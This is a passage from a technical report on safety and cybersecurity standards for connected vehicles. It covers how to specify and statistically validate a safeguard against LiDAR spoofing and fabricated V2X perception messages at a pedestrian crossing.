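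### What the current standards and rules cover

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken. A LiDAR that works as designed but can't see through a van has a *performance insufficiency*, and the van parked at the corner is the *triggering condition* that makes it dangerous. Manufacturers have to look for such combinations, reduce the risk and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO includes V2X information in this analysis where it can affect safety, so the analysis also covers a roadside camera that misses the child in heavy rain.

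ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and refers attacks on a vehicle's security weaknesses to ISO/SAE 21434, so very similar events can end up in different analyses. If a detector misses a child in an unusual costume, ISO 21448 applies, but if somebody designed the costume to fool the detector, the case presumably falls under ISO/SAE 21434. Because the car has to stop in both cases, the teams doing the two analyses should at least share a list of scenes.

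*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) sets requirements for a process in which engineers list possible attacks, estimate how harmful and how feasible each one is, and decide how to treat the risk. The list can include a certified sender reporting a nonexistent child. But the standard doesn't prescribe a specific technology or solution, so engineers have to decide how many outside sources are enough and how often a check may fail.

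UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is more specific, and vehicle types need approval under it in the countries that apply it. An annex pairs threats with mitigations that manufacturers have to use where relevant:

| Listed threat | Listed mitigation | Effect at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody impersonates a V2X sender | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | Stops an outsider who poses as the roadside unit |
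| Sybil attack | Store cryptographic keys securely | Makes tickets harder to steal, but doesn't limit how many a car uses at once |
| Information from an unreliable or untrusted source | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | Doesn't show whether a certified sender is reliable |
| Malicious V2X messages | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | A false report with a valid signature passes |
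| Interference with sensors | Secure the systems that have remote access | A laser aimed at the LiDAR needs no remote access |
| Falsified driving data, such as mileage or speed | Control access; comparing different sources "could" also help | The closest entry to a cross-check, but optional |

As examples of malicious V2X messages, the annex lists those in which cars report their own position and those that warn of hazards, but not collective perception messages. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records a proposal to replace platooning, an older V2X example, with cooperative awareness or manoeuvre coordination, and the current text names both.

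The regulation still requires an exhaustive risk assessment that includes interactions with external systems. If a listed mitigation isn't sufficient for a risk, the manufacturer has to add another appropriate one. Signatures don't protect against false data from a certified sender, so a manufacturer whose cars act on object lists needs a further check. The regulation doesn't specify what that check must achieve. Engineers could start their list of threats from ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Pre-standardization study on Misbehavior Detection; Release 2*, which has an annex on false collective perception messages.

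The revisions under way seem unlikely to settle the matter soon. In July 2026, ISO had a working draft of the second edition of ISO 21448, whose scope still excludes cybersecurity threats. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on that standard's new edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years. The new edition will refer to standards for external systems but won't cover the systems themselves, which presumably leaves out the roadside unit. The changes to Regulation No. 155 that GlobalAutoRegs lists for spring 2026 mainly concern vehicles built in stages, separately approved components and risks from the operators of automated vehicles, and none of the summaries mentions fabricated perception data.

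### Evidence about the sender

Even an honest object list is hard to use in a safety argument if the receiver doesn't know how the sender produced it. 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications Phase 2* (2025), published in February of that year, describes what a receiver needs to know:

- **Sensors.** A sensor built for adaptive cruise control measures speed along the road well, but may measure sideways speed badly. The child crosses in front of the waiting car, so her speed is sideways from its point of view.
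- **Operating conditions.** A camera that is reliable by day may be much less so at night or in fog, and the receiver needs to know whether the sender is currently within the conditions its sensors were built for.
- **Completeness.** The receiver has to be able to tell an empty area from one that the sender can't see.
- **Intended use.** If the sender brakes on the basis of its own data, its maker had to meet strict quality requirements. A roadside camera installed to count cars may never have had to.

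The European object message already covers part of this because it can describe a sensor's field of view and the free space within it. But 5GAA found that nobody had investigated these trust requirements thoroughly and that there was no agreed way to exchange the evidence. Sending all the evidence with every message is unrealistic because the descriptions can be far larger than the sensor data, they may help to identify a car or reveal trade secrets, and a sender may not want to be liable for them.

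5GAA suggests several ways to avoid this problem. A sender could transmit the unchanging facts once and repeat them whenever it changes its ticket, and the receiver would store them. It could send only the number of a standard class of equipment. Or the authority that approves a vehicle type could assess the evidence and issue a certificate, which the car would show to others. The certificate looks best for a safety argument because someone other than the manufacturer would have checked the facts. However, it would need broad agreement among manufacturers and authorities, and roadside units would need an approval process of their own.

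None of these options protects against fabricated data. An attacker who controls the waiting car also controls its certificate, which describes the car as it was when the authority approved it. The evidence helps a receiver judge honest senders.

The companion report, 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions phase 2* (2025), proposes organisations, mostly ISO, ETSI and SAE, that could standardise each type of evidence. It also names an ETSI working group that was already discussing the safety of V2X data exchange. The December 2025 rules for European production cars leave out collective perception, so they don't provide these standards.

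Without a common format, a manufacturer can still get the evidence directly from a sender it knows. This is impractical for passing cars, but the operator of a roadside unit can document the camera, its position and its blind spots, and agree to report changes. 5GAA leaves responsibility for an action mainly with the vehicle that performs it, so the turning car's manufacturer would have to check that documentation.

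### A requirement that a car can fail

The following version covers a removal attack on the turning car's LiDAR. The numbers are illustrative, and a real project would derive them from its own risk assessment.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Attack | An attacker uses one laser spoofer to remove a pedestrian from the car's LiDAR data. The attacker may also control one passing car's V2X unit and all its tickets, but not the roadside unit. |
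| Area | The whole crossing, at every junction on a published list |
| Sources | One roadside unit with its own camera or LiDAR, a surveyed position and a clear view of the crossing. Passing cars don't count. |
| Delay | The car commands braking within 0.8 seconds of the pedestrian coming into the unit's view. |
| Detection | At speeds up to 20 km/h, the car fails to stop before the crossing in less than 1% of attacks, provided that the pedestrian comes into the unit's view while the car is at least 10 metres away. |
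| False alarms | Without an attack, the car makes an unnecessary stop in less than 0.1% of passes. |
| Permitted reaction | Outside data may trigger braking of up to 4 m/s². It may not make the car ignore an object that its own sensors detect. |
| No source | If no valid message arrives for 0.5 seconds, the car treats the crossing as unknown and slows to a speed at which its own sensors are sufficient. |

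The car must be able to stop within 10 metres, even with a 0.8-second delay. Under ETSI's default rules, the unit may report a pedestrian only about every half second. Processing and transmission add about 0.14 seconds, based on the *CoInfra* measurements, which leaves 0.16 of the 0.8 seconds for the car's own computers. At 20 km/h, the car travels 4.4 metres during the delay, another 0.9 metres while the brakes respond, and 3.9 metres while braking at 4 m/s², for a total of 9.2 metres. At 30 km/h it would need almost 17 metres, so the requirement could not be met without the speed limit.

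This requirement is specific enough to rule out some designs. A car that followed CAD's rule of keeping its own map would fail it, because its LiDAR, when attacked, can show free ground where the roadside unit reports a child.

The safeguard also needs a matching requirement for data fabrication. Otherwise, because the false-alarm limit applies only when there is no attack, a manufacturer could score well on detection by making the car stop for any report from any sender. For instance, if the waiting car reports a nonexistent child and the roadside unit reports that it can see the spot and that it is empty, the requirement might allow the turning car a delay of at most five seconds. The engineers must test both requirements with the same software and thresholds.

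### How many trials are enough

ISO 21448 distinguishes an *acceptance criterion*, which defines the acceptable risk, from a *validation target*, which is the test result that would show that the system meets the criterion. Here the criterion is a miss rate below 1%, where a miss means that the car fails to stop. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of completing n trials without a miss is

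$$
(1-p)^n
$$

A system with a miss rate of 1% or more should have at most a 5% chance of passing, so

$$
0.99^n \le 0.05
\quad\Rightarrow\quad
n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1
$$

The validation target is therefore 299 trials without a miss, which supports a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Allowing one miss requires 473 trials, and allowing two requires 628. The engineers have to choose how many misses to allow before they start, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if they plan 299 trials, see a miss and keep adding trials until the result looks acceptable. If they change the software because of a miss, they have to restart the trial count from zero.

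The test is hard to pass even for a good system. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. Allowing two misses in 628 trials raises that chance to 39%. To have a 95% chance of passing the 299-trial test, a system could miss no more than about one attack in 5,800.

A safeguard can score perfectly on a small test and still have a substantial miss rate. PoseGuard raised an alarm in all 22 of its live simulation runs, which supports a miss rate below about 13%, but only for attacks and scenes like those tested.

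The engineers should run each attack twice, with V2X switched off and then on, and count only cases in which the car fails to stop without V2X. Otherwise, attacks that would have failed anyway would make the safeguard look more effective than it is. If the attack works in 87% of attempts, they need about 344 attempts to get 299 valid trials. The trials also have to be independent, because 299 frames from one recording, or 299 repeats of the same simulated scene, give little more information than a single trial.

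The car can also do well overall but poorly in one condition. If 30 of the 299 trials take place at night and the car passes them all, its miss rate at night could still be as high as 9.5%. Supporting the 1% limit for every combination of three kinds of weather and three versions of the attack would take nine sets of 299 trials, or 2,691 in total. Most of these would have to be simulated, with enough trials on a test track to check that the simulation is realistic.

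Testing the false-alarm limit takes more trials because the limit is stricter. By the same formula, showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 passes without an unnecessary stop. The manufacturer can collect these in ordinary driving by recording when the software would have stopped the car, without letting it brake. If a pass takes five seconds, the car makes ten checks per second and the checks are independent, meeting the limit means no more than about one false stop in 50,000 checks. The 5% false positive rate in the PoseGuard tests would be 2,500 times too high if every false positive stopped the car.

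### Letting the attacker adapt

A miss rate is an average over the scenes in the test, but an attacker can choose the scene. Suppose a lamp post hides a small part of the crossing from the roadside camera, and the attack always works when the child stands there. If each trial has a 1% chance of putting the child in that spot, there is a 5% chance that none of the 299 trials does and the car passes the test. An attacker who finds the spot can then succeed almost every time.

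The attacker can also switch to a different method. The MVIG attack got past CAD this way, and the simplest version of PosePert got past PoseGuard. A manufacturer that tested either defence only against the attack it was built for would have recorded a good result that soon became irrelevant.

So a deliberate search for failures needs to follow the random trials. A team that didn't develop the safeguard gets the software, the thresholds, the roadside unit's field of view and a fixed amount of time. The team may vary the timing, the child's position and clothing, and the messages from the compromised car. The developers fix every failure the team finds, add the scene to the test set and repeat the random trials.

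If the team finds nothing, the result shows that, say, four people with full access found no working attack in six weeks. It doesn't give a miss rate, but engineers can use it when they estimate the attack's feasibility under ISO/SAE 21434. Companion documents on assurance levels, attack feasibility and security testing may offer more detailed guidance. They were due in early 2026, according to HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), and Krzeszewski reports that the document on testing will become part of the new edition.

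A requirement still has to limit what the attacker can do, or no car could pass. An assessor might reasonably object to the model requirement's limit of one laser, because an attacker could aim a second laser at the roadside sensor, which doesn't move. The manufacturer would then have to add a second source or justify the limit in its threat analysis.

### Where no outside source is guaranteed

Outside data can't make up for weak sensors in places where that data may be absent. Suppose a car is allowed to miss at most 1% of the pedestrians an attacker tries to hide from it, but misses 3% on its own. If 70% of junctions have a roadside unit that catches practically all of those misses, the average falls to 0.9%. That average meets the requirement, but the car still misses 3% at every junction without a unit, and an attacker can pick one of those. The car's perception therefore has to meet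 the requirement by itself wherever coverage isn't guaranteed, which is nearly everywhere in Europe today because there are so few roadside units.

An earlier analysis, 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications* (2021), rated the hazard of a remotely operated car receiving a wrong instruction. It assigned the hazard level D, the strictest of the four automotive safety integrity levels (A to D), unless the car's own sensors can check the instruction, in which case ordinary quality management is enough.

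A safeguard against sensor attacks can't be given the lower rating, because the car needs the outside data when its own sensors are wrong. If the safety argument depended on the roadside unit alone then, the camera, the software and the radio link might all have to meet a very strict standard. It is usually easier to make the car's own perception good enough and treat outside data as an extra layer.

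Some operators can guarantee coverage. ISO 21448 mentions automated valet parking, where the garage and the car can share object detection. The operator controls the building, can monitor its sensors and can keep cars out when a sensor fails. A shuttle on a fixed route with a roadside unit at every junction would be similar.

Even then, the car has to cope when messages stop. For remotely operated cars, 5GAA suggested monitoring the time since the last message, slowing down after one limit and stopping after a longer one. This works well in a garage, but on a street a stopped car can block traffic. It also doesn't fully protect against an attacker who jams the radio while hiding the child from the LiDAR, because the car slows down but its LiDAR still doesn't detect her. The test set should include this combination, and to pass it the car would need another sensor of its own, such as a camera,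 that detects her at low speed.

### What an assessor can check

Regulation No. 155 already gives an assessor some means of checking. The manufacturer has to test its security measures before approval, and the approval authority, or a technical service working for it, has to test a vehicle as well. The authority's tests are only a sample, concentrated on the highest risks. If an assessor repeats 30 trials they choose themselves, a car that misses 10% of attacks has a 96% chance of missing at least one. For a car that misses 2%, the chance is only 45%. A short repeat can therefore expose a badly wrong claim but can't confirm the 1%.

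The assessor should also visit some of the listed junctions without notice. The assessor needs only a roadside receiver to check that the unit is transmitting and that the area it reports as visible includes the whole crossing. The operator's records show how often the unit was out of service. On a later visit, the assessor might find that something new, such as a bus shelter, blocks the camera.

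After approval, manufacturers have to confirm at least once a year that their security measures still work. For this safeguard, the yearly check should include any attack published since the previous check, adapted to the car's own defences.
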